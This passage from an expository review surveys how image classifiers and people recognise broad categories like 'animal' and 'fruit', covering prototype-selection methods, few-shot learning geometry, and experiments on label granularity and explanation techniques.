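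The most tightly controlled test so far uses "visual anagrams", generated images that look like one thing upright and another when rotated. Boger and Firestone (2026), in *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, made six, including a dog that becomes a boot and an elephant that becomes a sofa. In one experiment, people searched for a target among six pictures and found it 108 milliseconds faster when it was the only animal or the only non-animal. Both conditions used the same pictures at different rotations, so texture could not explain the advantage. The advantage disappeared when Boger and Firestone replaced the pictures with blobs of the same proportions or with written words.

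In *Perceiving animacy in 'identical' images*, Boger and Firestone conclude that vision represents animacy itself. Reviewers for *eLife* called the evidence solid but wanted a more cautious conclusion, because rotation may still change how the parts of an image appear to fit together. If the result holds, people see "animal" partly by recognising the picture as a dog or an elephant, so their criterion would be closer to a set of detectors for subclasses.

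More seriously for the present question, these studies mostly compare animals with manufactured objects. Boger and Firestone note that their results might reflect the difference between natural and man-made things, and suggest testing rocks, trees and lakes. The same doubt applies to curvature, because a mushroom or a pear is as curved as many animals. A network that has to separate animals from plants and food as well as from manufactured objects may need additional cues.

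### Why fruit may be harder to explain than animals

The closest evidence on fruit comes from pictures reduced to texture. *Using texture synthesis to identify the features supporting coarse and fine object categorization* (Henderson, Wehbe and Tarr, 2024) tested people on versions of photographs that matched the originals' statistics at different layers of a neural network. Some versions kept only simple features, while others kept more complex ones. With the simplest versions, people judged broad classes better than basic-level ones, and identified some natural classes, such as "insect" and "vegetable", more often than chance. In a follow-up, *Cortical representations supporting coarse and fine object categorization* (Henderson, Park and colleagues, 2025), people did best with natural objects and with colour pictures.

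Fruit might therefore have a recognisable range of colours and textures, despite the few attributes students listed for it. But choosing between broad classes can be easier simply because they look more different, as animals and vehicles do. Fruits are harder to tell from vegetables, and Rosch and Mervis had to put the tomato in both lists. Their vegetables also included pumpkins and aubergines, which are fruits by WordNet's definition. Texture could not settle these cases, because people classify fruits and vegetables partly by how they eat them, while WordNet defines a fruit by its function in the plant.

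Most animals have eyes, many are symmetrical and curved, and large groups such as birds share visible features that people can name. If a network used these cues to recognise animals, its criterion would be much simpler than a list of species, and Mann's conjecture would be less plausible for "animal" than for "fruit". However, a network may rely on different cues from people, and even if it used curvature, a viewer would have to notice the curves in photographs that also show fur, legs and a meadow. Texforms might help, because they remove most of what a viewer would otherwise look at.

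## The mathematics of choosing representative examples

Anyone explaining "animal" with photographs has to choose which ones to show, and a careless choice could leave out all the fish. Statisticians and computer scientists treat this choice as an optimisation problem. They write a formula that scores any set of images, and a program searches for the set with the best score. Each formula in effect defines "representative", and the number of images a class needs depends on that definition.

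### Covering a class with balls

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, treat each prototype as the centre of a ball. The user picks a measure of distance between images and a radius, and a prototype covers every image that lies within the radius. A good set of prototypes covers as many images of its own class as possible, covers few images of other classes, and is small. Bien and Tibshirani combine these aims into one quantity to minimise:

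U + W + λP

U is the number of training images that no prototype of their own class covers, W is the number of times a prototype covers an image of another class, and P is the number of prototypes. The constant λ is the penalty for each prototype added. Bien and Tibshirani usually set it to one divided by the number of training images, which is so small that the penalty only matters when sets of prototypes otherwise do equally well.

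Nobody knows a fast way to find the exact minimum, so the method uses a "greedy" program that adds one prototype at a time. At each step, it scores every image by taking the number of uncovered images of the same class that the image would cover, then subtracting the number of images of other classes it would cover and λ. The program adds the image with the highest score and stops when no score is above zero.

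Bien and Tibshirani tried this on 7,291 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The first prototype was a "1" that covered 986 of the 1,005 ones and four images of other digits. With the radius that gave the fewest errors on new digits, the program chose 3,372 prototypes, including 7 of the ones, 493 of the 1,194 zeros and 661 of the 731 twos. The counts differ widely because every ball has the same radius, so a class with more variation needs more balls. An earlier method made each ball as large as possible, but they point out that one large ball can hide interesting differences within a class.

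The program chose 3,372 prototypes, but only the first 458 covered any new image besides themselves. The other 2,914 added only themselves to the images covered, so they did not summarise anything. This weakens the program's apparent advantage for a class like "animal", which is that it automatically gives varied classes more prototypes.

Careful selection of examples can add little when a class has many dissimilar parts. Suppose a class consists of 50 equally common kinds, and each image covers only its own kind. Ten well-chosen images cover ten kinds, or 20%. Ten random images cover about 18% on average, or 1 − (49/50)¹⁰, because they sometimes repeat a kind. Selection helps more with larger sets, since 50 well-chosen images cover every kind and 50 random ones cover only about 64% on average. It also helps when some kinds are much more common than others. If ten of the 50 kinds supplied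 80% of the photographs, one image of each would cover 80% of the photographs, though still only a fifth of the kinds.

### Matching the distribution of a class

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argues that prototypes alone are rarely enough to convey a complex set of data. Its method, MMD-critic, also selects "criticisms", which are images that the prototypes represent badly.

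The method needs a kernel, a function k that gives a high number for two similar images and a number near zero for two dissimilar ones. If x₁ to xₙ are the images of the class and z₁ to zₘ are the prototypes, the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between them is:

MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between images of the class, which doesn't depend on the prototypes. The second lowers MMD² when the prototypes are similar to the images of the class, and the third raises it when they are similar to each other. A greedy algorithm starts with no prototypes and repeatedly adds the image that lowers MMD² the most. If the kernel meets certain conditions, this achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the greatest possible reduction.

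To find criticisms, the program calculates a "witness function" for each remaining image, which is its average similarity to the class minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means the prototypes under-represent images like this one, and a large negative value means they over-represent them. The program picks images with large values of either sign, using an added term to favour criticisms that differ from each other.

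Suppose that 65% of the images of a class show mammals, 30% birds and 5% fish, and that the kernel is 1 for two images of the same group and 0 otherwise. MMD² is then the sum of the squared differences between each group's share of the images and its share of the prototypes. With three prototypes, the best choice is two mammals and a bird, which gives an MMD² of 0.004. The witness function is then largest for fish, so a fish would be the first criticism. One of each gives 0.18, because it makes fish a third of the prototypes. Bien and Tibshirani's method would choose one of each if every prototype covered its whole group. Prototypes should match the distribution if they are meant to show viewers which animals are common, and cover the class if they are meant to show how far the label extends.

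Kim and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which people saw six groups of animals, such as red foxes and kit foxes, and assigned a new photograph to one of them. On average, people chose correctly 87.5% of the time with prototypes and criticisms, 75% with prototypes alone, 55% with randomly chosen images and 56% with a hundred or more images per group. They were fastest with prototypes alone. But the study had only four participants, a weakness that Jitkrittum (2017) raised in slides also titled *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!* The results varied too much to show whether criticisms helped. The groups were also narrow, and nobody asked participants to predict what a classifier would do.

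Another problem, raised in *UniPROT* (Chanda, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), is that many selection methods implicitly give prototypes unequal weights. One prototype may stand for thousands of images and another for a handful, but viewers who see them side by side can't tell. *UniPROT* therefore requires every prototype to represent an equal share of the data, and reports that this improved the representation of rare classes. The requirement has a drawback for a class like the one with 50 kinds. Each of ten prototypes would have to represent a tenth of the images, but no kind makes up more than a fiftieth, so each prototype would have to stand for several kinds it doesn't resemble.

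### Covering the images without showing the criterion

Neither U + W + λP nor MMD² has a term for the classifier. If one network recognises animals by their eyes and another by the grass behind them, and both label every training image correctly, each method selects the same prototypes for both networks.

*Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) overlooks this when it applies MMD-critic to photographs of aeroplanes from CIFAR, a standard collection of small images. The prototypes showed passenger planes in the sky, while many of the criticisms showed planes on white backgrounds. The survey correctly concludes that most planes in the collection are in the sky, but it also concludes that the sky "is important for the plane". A classifier might well rely on the sky, but this selection couldn't show that, because it didn't involve a classifier.

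Poché and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to compare images by the network activity they produce instead of by their pixels. Kim and colleagues did this with ImageNet photographs, representing each with 2,048 numbers from a trained network. This uses the network to select examples but may still not isolate the criterion, because activity that distinguishes a spaniel from a terrier also affects the distances between images, even if the "animal" label doesn't depend on it.

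Examples of a class can vary widely even when a simple rule is enough to recognise them. Bien and Tibshirani's program kept 493 handwritten zeros as prototypes, even with a distance that discounts the thickness and tilt of the strokes. Yet a person could describe a zero as a single closed loop with nothing attached, and a classifier could respond to just that. The 493 prototypes reflect how differently people write zeros, but they don't measure how complicated a rule for recognising zeros has to be.

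Bien and Tibshirani also note that their method keeps images from the middle of a class, whereas "condensation" methods, designed to speed up classification, tend to keep those on the boundary between classes. Images from the middle better show what a class usually looks like, while those on the boundary, such as a coral that the classifier labels "animal" and a fern that it doesn't, show more about what the classifier requires.

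The gap between the number of images needed and the length of the written rule is widest when the rule combines features, as in the earlier example of "any three of eight". Six images can show every minimal case of "any two of four", but "any five of ten" takes 252, though both rules have the same number of words.

Even all 252 images would not establish the rule, because every one of them also fits "any four of ten". To exclude that, a viewer has to see an image with four of the features that does not get the label. Someone who already knew the ten features, and knew that only how many were present mattered, would need just two images, one with five features that gets the label and one with four that doesn't. The number of examples needed therefore depends on what the viewer assumes as well as on the class. Bayesian teaching takes this into account by modelling what a learner will infer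 from the examples it chooses.

If all members of a class share the feature that the classifier uses, one image is enough to show it, however varied the class is. But that image doesn't tell the viewer which feature it is. Suppose a photograph has 20 noticeable features, one of which is the classifier's criterion, and each of the other 19 appears in half of the class's images, independently of the rest. After five more images, the expected number of irrelevant features that have appeared in every picture is 19/32, or less than one. Neither selection method looks for images that separate the features in this way. In Mann's terms, both methods produce samples, which someone still has to turn into exemplars.

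### Atypical members

A broad class contains many unusual members, and deciding how to treat them is hard. Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, tested four methods that explain a single decision by finding the training examples that contributed most to it. One of the two tasks was to distinguish photographs of dogs from photographs of fish. Three of the methods kept returning the same few images, whichever photograph they were explaining. These images were "class outliers", training examples on which the network makes large errors, and the ones returned most often were ambiguous even to people.

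The fourth method, relative influence, modifies an older one, influence functions, to suppress outliers. With two images per explanation, the images it chose had an average similarity of 0.74 to the photograph being explained, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.50 for influence functions. It also drew on 37% of the training images, while influence functions drew on about 10%.

To test whether the methods identified what a model had learned, Nematov and colleagues planted rules in a collection of text messages, for example by labelling all French messages as spam. They trained a model on the messages, confirmed that it had learned the rules, and used each method to explain the model's decisions on messages to which a rule applied. The same rule applied to 76% of the examples chosen by influence functions, but to only 20% of those chosen by relative influence. The second figure was lower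 because messages that followed or broke the planted rules were often difficult for the model, and relative influence had discarded them as outliers.

These methods explain single decisions, but the same choice arises in selecting images for a whole class. Leaving out the sea cucumbers and corals makes the set look more coherent but may hide part of the criterion, while including them can fill a small set with unusual images. MMD-critic is a reasonable compromise because it shows the unusual images separately, so viewers know they are unusual.

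### How many prototypes recent methods use

Researchers have increasingly abandoned the idea that one prototype is enough for every class. According to *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, early models mostly used one per class because this was simple and needed little computation, while later models used several for classes that vary widely or form separate clusters. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) still averages 16 images into a single prototype for each class, though performance levelled off after about four. It notes that one average under-represents a class whose images fall into several visual subgroups, and leaves the question of how many prototypes each class needs to future work. Kim and colleagues also left this open in 2016, since users of their method, MMD-critic, have to choose the number themselves.

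Some networks compare parts of a new image with stored prototypes and derive the label from the similarities. These prototypes are part of the network's criterion, unlike those that a separate program selects. *ProtoSolo* (2025) bases each decision on only one prototype, yet matches the accuracy of the best interpretable methods on bird species and car models. *OPAL* (2026) compared one, three, five and ten prototypes per class. With up to five, the prototypes generally picked out meaningful parts of the image, but with ten, a few covered uninformative areas or the background. *OPAL* suggests that a class has only a limited number of distinctive regions.

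That explanation makes sense for a class such as a single bird species, where extra prototypes have to show more parts of the same kind of body. Extra prototypes would be more useful for "animal", because they could show different kinds of body. Poché and colleagues describe a method that checks whether colour or shape produced a match by changing the hue or shape of an image and measuring how much the similarity score changes.

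Bien and Tibshirani's method sets the number of prototypes for each class automatically, but the user must first fix the radius, which determines how similar two images must be for one to stand for the other. The number of prototypes "animal" needs therefore depends on the radius, ranging from one for all animals if the radius is large enough to one per image if it is small enough.

### Learning a class from a few examples

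The question of how many examples to choose has a more definite answer if the goal is to recognise new members of the class. *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky, 2022) derives a formula for a simple learner's error rate after training on a few images.

The learner represents each image as a point given by a trained network's activity, so the images of a class form a cloud. It receives m images of each of two new classes, averages each set to estimate the centre of that class's cloud, and assigns a new image to the class with the nearer average. Sorscher and colleagues used a network trained on 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested the learner on pairs from 1,000 other classes, such as coati and numbat. The learner was right 92.0% of the time with one image of each class and 98.6% with five, compared with 50% for guessing.

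The formula treats each cloud as an ellipsoid. For test images from class *a*, with *b* as the rival class, the probability of error is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), whose main terms are:

SNR = ½ × [d² + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √[1/(D·m) + o_b/m + o_a]

Here R_a and R_b are the radii of the two clouds, and d is the distance between their centres divided by R_a. D is the effective number of dimensions in which class *a* varies. The terms o_a and o_b measure how much each class varies along the line joining the two centres. A higher ratio means fewer errors.

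Wider classes are much harder to learn. Suppose that the two radii are equal, that neither class varies along the line between the centres, and that D is 35, roughly what Sorscher and colleagues estimated for their network. The ratio then reduces to ½d²√(D·m). If d² is 0.5, the learner is wrong about 7% of the time after one image of each class. Doubling both radii without moving the centres lowers d² to 0.125 and raises the error rate to 36%. The learner would then need 16 images of each class to get back to 7%.

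However, a broad class probably also varies in more ways, and the formula implies that this helps. When images differ in many independent directions, the differences tend to average out, so the distance from a new image to the learner's examples becomes more predictable. If D also quadrupled in the illustration, four images would be enough instead of 16. Dimension seems to matter in real networks, too. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* (St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris, 2024) found that dimension accounted for most of the differences in accuracy between layers in most networks examined, whereas in the human visual cortex the distance between centres did.

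A wide class has a further disadvantage against a compact one, because the term (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m is negative for the wide class. A single photograph of an animal probably lies far from the centre of "animal", so the next animal may lie closer to the example of the rival class. With one example of each of two flowers, the learner recognised 87% of prairie gentians but only 44% of plumbagos, which is worse than guessing. This bias shrinks as examples are added. It may not arise if the alternative to "animal" is everything else, which is at least as varied.

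More examples cannot remove o_a, the variation of the class along the line towards its rival. If some animals resemble plants in the network's activity, a learner that compares images only with the two class averages will keep misclassifying those animals as plants, however many photographs it is trained on.

Unlike a person, this learner has access to all the numbers in a layer, and it can succeed even if nobody can say what its average stands for. It may not even need pictures. *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* (Li, Sorscher and Sompolinsky, 2024) describes how researchers aligned the centres of image classes with numerical representations of their names, and could then distinguish new classes using words alone. A name can therefore locate a class in a network's activity without explaining what its members have in common there.

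Recent measurements suggest that the direction of the variation within a class matters more than its size. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) classified ImageNet photographs by comparing the activity each produced in a large vision network with the centres of all 1,000 classes. Among 89 classes with almost the same radius, accuracy ranged from 61.8% to 99.6%. For each class, a few other classes accounted for the errors. Avidan and colleagues then rotated each class's cloud of points at random around its own centre, which kept its size the same but stopped it from pointing towards other classes. Average accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100%.

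These were ImageNet's narrow classes, and the centres came from many images instead of a few. But if the same holds for broad classes, starfish and herons could lie far apart in a network's activity without making "animal" hard to recognise. The difficult animals would be those, such as flower-like sea anemones, that lie towards another class.

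## Experiments on networks trained to recognise broad classes

A network that recognises both starfish and herons as animals might use a feature they share, a separate detector for each, or backgrounds such as beaches and reeds. Researchers cannot tell which by inspecting its millions of weights, so they change the labels, the photographs or the network itself and measure how its outputs change.

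### An animal detector made from an existing network

Jérémie and Perrinet ran the most detailed test for "animal". They retrained VGG 16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, on 2,000 photographs, half of them of animals, and tested it on 1,200 others. They built a detector for artefacts in the same way. For comparison, one version of the animal detector had no retraining and added up the probabilities that the original network gave to every animal label. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would give 50%. The last column is for a separate collection of 1,200 photographs, on which people who saw each picture only briefly scored about 80%.

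| Version | Original photographs | Upside down | Greyscale | Separate collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow answers added up | 99 | 96 | 96 | 95 |
| Last layer retrained | 97 | 94 | 95 | 94 |
| All layers retrained | 96 | 94 | 93 | 92 |
| Last layer retrained on distorted photographs | 95 | 93 | 93 | 88 |

Colour can't be the main cue, since removing it lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points. Jérémie and Perrinet found that rotating the photographs by random angles had a larger effect, reducing the accuracy of the version that adds up answers for narrow classes from 99% to 85%. The version retrained on distorted photographs still averaged 91%.

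They then removed up to 12 of the 13 convolutional layers, starting from the end of the network, and retrained the rest. Accuracy stayed near 84%, the level of an earlier model of rapid human vision, and fell slightly only after they had removed nine or more layers. The early layers of such a network respond to edges and simple textures, and none detects a particular species such as the leopard, so a network can do much of this task without recognising species. The shortened networks were less robust, however. With eight layers removed, accuracy on rotated pictures averaged 73%. Because they retrained each shortened network, the experiment shows which features are sufficient for detecting animals, but the full network may use others.

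In a more direct test of the full network, Jérémie and Perrinet cut the test photographs into square patches and shuffled them, without training the network further. Accuracy held up with patches 64 pixels wide, which divide a picture into 16 pieces, but dropped sharply at 32 pixels. An animal in 16 shuffled pieces has no intact outline, so the network cannot depend on the whole silhouette. It could be using an eye, or a stretch of fur or lawn.

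Mid-level features also seem to separate living things from other things in a different type of network. *Deep Residual Network Predicts Cortical Representation and Organization of Visual Features* used the layers of a ResNet, one at a time, to predict how the human brain responds to pictures. The predicted responses separated biological objects, other objects and background scenes when they came from layers 10 to 19, but not when they came from the first layer. This fits the evidence that mid-level features help people detect animals, though the grouping is in the predicted brain responses and may be weaker in the network's own activity.

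### Whether "animal" is an arbitrary group

As a control, Jérémie and Perrinet drew 500 of the thousand labels at random and trained the network to separate photographs of those classes from the rest. Its accuracy was low, close to the 64% reached by a network trained on animals from scratch, without ImageNet's narrow labels. This suggests that networks can't learn every large group of classes equally well.

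This comparison is informative because the network trained on only 1,000 animal photographs, an average of two or three from each of ImageNet's 398 animal classes. It could reach 97% because what it learned from terriers and finches also applied to other animals. In a random group, learning that teapots belong does not help the network predict whether otters do. This suggests that "animal" is more than an arbitrary collection of classes, and that the features of VGG 16 already place most animals on the same side of a boundary.

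Oddly, the version that adds up narrow answers also scored near chance on the random group used as a control. If a network names the right class for seven photographs in ten, and half of its mistakes happen to fall on the correct side of the grouping, adding up its answers should give about 85%, however arbitrary the group. Jérémie and Perrinet attribute the failure to the lack of any link in meaning between the labels, but that should make no difference to a sum. They may have made a mistake in building or scoring the random set, so its result deserves less weight than the others.

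The features also limit what the experiment can show, because VGG 16 was already good at separating species before it was retrained to detect animals. Like any linear classifier, the retrained last layer could rely on one feature common to all animals or give separate weights to fur, feathers and scales. The experiment is therefore evidence against an arbitrary list, but it doesn't show whether the layer uses one shared feature or several overlapping ones. Training from scratch on the broad label would avoid the problem, but Jérémie and Perrinet tried this and got a poor result, which they attribute to the limits they had set on computation.

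### What happens to the subclasses

Other experiments show that networks can learn arbitrary groups if they have enough photographs. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into five pairs: aeroplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. A ResNet learned to label every training photograph correctly.

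By the end of such training, all photographs with the same label usually produce almost the same activity in the last layer before the output, which researchers call neural collapse. Yang and colleagues found that the network still distinguished aeroplanes from dogs, though the difference had become very small. They had a program divide each pair into two clusters, without telling it what the photographs showed, and trained a simple classifier on the clusters. The classifier identified the original ten classes in new photographs with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a network that had learned all ten labels. The clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the training data.

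An aeroplane and a dog share no obvious visible feature that a frog and a car lack, so the network presumably detects each separately and combines them late. Yang and colleagues instead trained a network on natural groups, the 20 predefined ones in CIFAR-100, each containing five related classes. This network mixed similar subclasses. It mixed crabs with lobsters but not with snails, spiders or worms, and bicycles with motorcycles but not with buses or trains. When the same classes were grouped at random, the network separated them much more clearly. If this also holds for "animal", a network would probably have far fewer than 398 separate detectors, perhaps one for each cluster of animals that look alike.

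But a difference that remains in the activity may not affect the label, because the output layer might treat both clusters the same way. To rule that out, someone would have to change the activity and see whether the label changes. Yang and colleagues found the effect in two families of networks but not in VGG, which Jérémie and Perrinet used.

Subclasses can also still be told apart in the activity of networks trained on broad labels that people use. Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan (2021), in *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations*, trained small networks on photographs of 30 familiar things under ten labels, including mammal, fruit, vegetable and tool. Although the network never received labels such as "banana" or "lemon", a linear classifier trained afterwards on its activity picked the right one of the 30 things 80% of the time, compared with 87%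 for a network trained on all 30 names.

When Ahn and colleagues instead assigned each test photograph to the broad class with the nearest average, they were right 89% of the time, so a single average can represent a broad class fairly well even when its subclasses remain distinct. However, each broad class contained only three subclasses. The mammals were lions, gazelles and orangutans, which are much more alike than starfish and herons.

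Testing a network on kinds it has never seen is a more direct way to tell whether it has learned a shared criterion or separate detectors. A network that has learned something common to all fruit should classify a new fruit as fruit, whereas one with a detector for each familiar fruit may not. Santurkar and colleagues designed their tasks, such as the one that ends with buckeyes and acorns, to test this. Networks fell well short on the new kinds, even with training methods meant to make them more robust, while the change did not significantly affect people's performance. At least part of what the networks had learned was evidently specific to the kinds in their training photographs. Jérémie and Perrinet's 97% result doesn't contradict this, because they drew their training and test photographs from the same classes.

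### Training with broad labels or narrow ones

If all animals lie on one side of a simple boundary, a network that only has to recognise animals should gain little from learning to tell different animals apart. Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training* with photographs of cats, dogs, cars and trucks. They trained some networks on two broad labels and others on all four names, then added up the second group's outputs within each broad class. Training on the four names never helped to separate animals from vehicles, but it consistently helped to separate cats and trucks from dogs and cars.

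Pirovano and colleagues attribute the difference to where the boundaries lie. Paws or wheels are enough to separate animals from vehicles, so a boundary between cats and dogs is redundant. The mixed grouping needs that boundary, and the four names help the network find it. This is good evidence that a broad class can have a simpler criterion than a list of its members, but only for a class of two furry, four-legged pets. With four kinds of animal, including birds, and four kinds of vehicle, the narrow names did help when training photographs were scarce. The networks were also very small, with a single hidden layer of a few dozen units.

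Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, found that 18-layer networks classified both animals and fruit more accurately when trained on narrow labels than on broad ones. A network separating six kinds of animal from four kinds of vehicle misclassified 1.6% of new photographs after training on the broad labels and 0.8% after training on the narrow ones. For a network separating eight kinds of fruit from nine kinds of vegetable, the error rates were 10.4% and 6.9%. Narrow labels reduced the error rate by more percentage points for fruit but by a larger proportion for animals, so the experiment doesn't show that recognising fruit depends more on subclasses than recognising animals does.

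Separating fruit from vegetables was much harder than separating animals from vehicles, at least with the smaller network and fewer photographs that Chen and colleagues used for fruit and vegetables. The choice of labels probably contributed. The vegetables included mushrooms as well as botanical fruits such as cucumbers and peppers, and a network may have to learn some of these one by one.

These results give developers a reason to train on narrow labels and merge the answers, which was also the most accurate approach in Jérémie and Perrinet's experiment. But merging makes the class harder to explain, because the criterion then always includes a separate output for every subclass, even when a simpler rule would have been nearly as accurate.

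### Texture, background and the choice of alternatives

Ahn and colleagues tested whether their networks used shape or texture by showing them images in which the outline of one object had the surface of another. When the networks had to choose a broad class, none followed shape more often than texture, whichever labels they had been trained on. But two networks trained on both broad and narrow labels favoured shape when choosing among the 30 narrower classes. The networks therefore seem to depend heavily on surfaces, such as fur or peel, when recognising broad classes.

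Background surfaces could matter as much as those on the animal. Jérémie and Perrinet mention evidence that a photograph's overall statistics are not enough to categorise it, citing 2010 work by Wichmann and colleagues which found that the balance between fine and coarse detail is insufficient. This rules out only the crudest use of context. A network could still recognise grass or water and count it as evidence for an animal.

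A classifier's criterion also depends on what it has to exclude. Most of the photographs without animals in Jérémie and Perrinet's original set showed artefacts (manufactured objects), and animals and artefacts rarely appear together. Reversing the artefact detector's answers could therefore identify animals. Jérémie and Perrinet removed this shortcut by building a stricter set in which the other photographs showed neither animals nor artefacts. Reversing the artefact detector's answers no longer worked, and the animal detector became less accurate but still scored above 80%. It had evidently learned something about animals or their usual surroundings beyond the absence of artefacts.

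This makes the stricter set a better guide to the criterion than the original, but it doesn't show whether the detector responds to the deer or the meadow around it. Testing that would require showing the detector meadows without deer and deer on a plain background, then comparing how often each gets the label. The shuffled photographs can't answer the question either, because shuffling leaves pieces of the meadow as intact as pieces of the deer.

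### How networks arrange animals, food and vehicles

Another approach is to look at which images a network treats as similar. Broad classes often have little influence on these similarities in networks trained on narrow labels. *Deep Neural Networks as a Computational Model for Human Shape Sensitivity* found that networks' activity reflected broad categories, but much less than it reflected shape. Peterson, Soulos and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Hierarchical Visual Representations in Deep Neural Networks Using Hierarchical Linguistic Labels*, found no clear hierarchy in a network trained on ImageNet's thousand labels. When they replaced these with 308 basic-level labels, such as "dog", the network's activity divided into dogs, other natural things and artificial things, although no label marked which things were natural.

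This finding is compatible with the accurate animal detector that Jérémie and Perrinet built from a network trained on the same thousand labels. A detector needs only one direction in the network's activity along which animals differ from other things, whereas the distance between two images depends on every direction, and most of them may reflect colour, pose or breed.

Training on very few labels changes the arrangement more. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, found the directions in which CLIP's activity varied most across ImageNet photographs. They split the photographs in half along each of the first three directions, which gave eight classes of roughly 94,000 to 221,000 photographs, and trained networks from scratch on these classes. The networks clearly separated animals, food and vehicles, although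 none of these was a label. They also matched people's judgements of similarity better than networks trained on ImageNet's thousand narrow labels.

The results depended on how the eight classes were chosen. When Mehta and Bonner derived the classes from raw pixels, which reflected properties such as brightness, the networks resembled activity in the higher visual areas of the brain less than untrained networks did. Eight classes defined by hand worked almost as well as those derived from CLIP, which suggests that the networks' success did not come only from what CLIP had learned from captions. Mehta and Bonner formed the hand-defined classes by asking whether a thing is natural or manufactured, small or large, and usually indoors or outdoors. The last distinction rewards a network for using the background, so a network can arrange objects much as people do and still rely on context.

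The most thorough comparison with people is in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024), later published in *Nature* (Google DeepMind, 2025). In the study, 473 people saw three images at a time and picked the odd one out. When the three images came from broadly different categories, a person agreed with the majority of the others 62% of the time. Existing vision networks agreed with the majority 36% to 57% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The same networks scored higher, at 70% to 94%, when two of the images belonged to one class and the third did not.

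One of the weaker networks placed lizards close to some plants and fruits because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. To correct such errors, Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted a large network to match people's odd-one-out choices. They used it to generate many more such choices for ImageNet photographs, then trained other networks to reproduce them. Agreement with people on the broad comparisons rose to between 66% and 69%, and lizards moved closer to other animals.

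Models that also handle language had the same problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now old, did about as well as the better vision networks or slightly better, but clearly worse than the adjusted ones. Yet such models often name broad categories almost perfectly, so naming them correctly evidently doesn't require grouping images as people do.

The adjustment also made every network better at Santurkar and colleagues' tasks, in which the test photographs show new subclasses. Networks can therefore learn criteria for broad classes that depend less on the particular kinds they were trained on. Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that this helps when a photograph of a lizard is the only example of "animal". The original network represents the photograph as similar to a plant or a fruit, while the adjusted network represents it as similar to other animals. How well an example represents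 a broad class thus depends on the network as well as the photograph.

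## Tests of explanations that divide a class into subgroups

If six photographs are too few to explain "fruit", a direct solution is to sort the class into groups and show examples of each. Networks that have learned only the broad label often still produce different activity for different subclasses, so a program may be able to find the groups by itself. Some methods sort photographs by the activity they produce, and others by the image areas or concepts that led to the label. Still others start from a hierarchy of classes and explain each level separately.

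### One generated image for each group

Methods that generate an image to maximise a unit's activation usually produce one picture per unit. If the unit responds to both red and green peppers, the picture may mix the two. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2016) instead generated a picture for each type of image, or "facet", that activates the unit.

The researchers took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of an ImageNet class and recorded the 4,096 numbers that a late layer of the network produced for each. They reduced these numbers to two coordinates, which placed similar photographs close together on a map, and divided the map into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 photographs nearest the centre and started the usual search from this blurry average instead of random noise.

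The ten pictures for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper, several red ones, and green ones on the plant. "Grocery store" is nearly as mixed as a broad class, and its pictures showed rows of produce, a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. Two of the produce pictures were poor evidence for the label, because the network ranked "grocery store" second for both, behind "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other.

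The clusters depend on everything the layer encodes about a photograph, including things that don't affect the label. Stuffed peppers formed a cluster, but the search that started from them produced an image of a whole pepper. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the unit may not respond to the stuffing, though whole peppers may be so common that the search drifts towards them. The researchers judged the images by eye and did not test whether people could use them to predict the network's outputs.

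### Grouping the reasons for a label

Clustering explanations instead of images should avoid this problem. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) does this with a method called spectral relevance analysis. It begins with layer-wise relevance propagation, a highlighting method that passes the score for a label backwards through the network. At each step, it divides a unit's share of the score among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has 8 points and two others contributed 3 and 1 to it, they receive 6 and 2. The result is a map of pixel values that add up to the original score. Spectral relevance analysis makes a map for every picture in a class, shrinks the maps to the same size, and groups similar ones.

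Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to the 9,963 photographs of PASCAL VOC 2007 and a Fisher vector classifier, an older type that isn't a neural network. The maps for "horse" fell into four clusters. One highlighted horses and riders, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted a source tag, a copyright mark near the bottom of about a fifth of the horse photographs. The classifier no longer recognised the horse in one of these photographs after the researchers removed the tag, and it labelled a sports car "horse" after they added the tag to the picture. Its accuracy didn't reveal this problem, because its average precision on horses was 80%, against 82% for a neural network that relied on the animals themselves.

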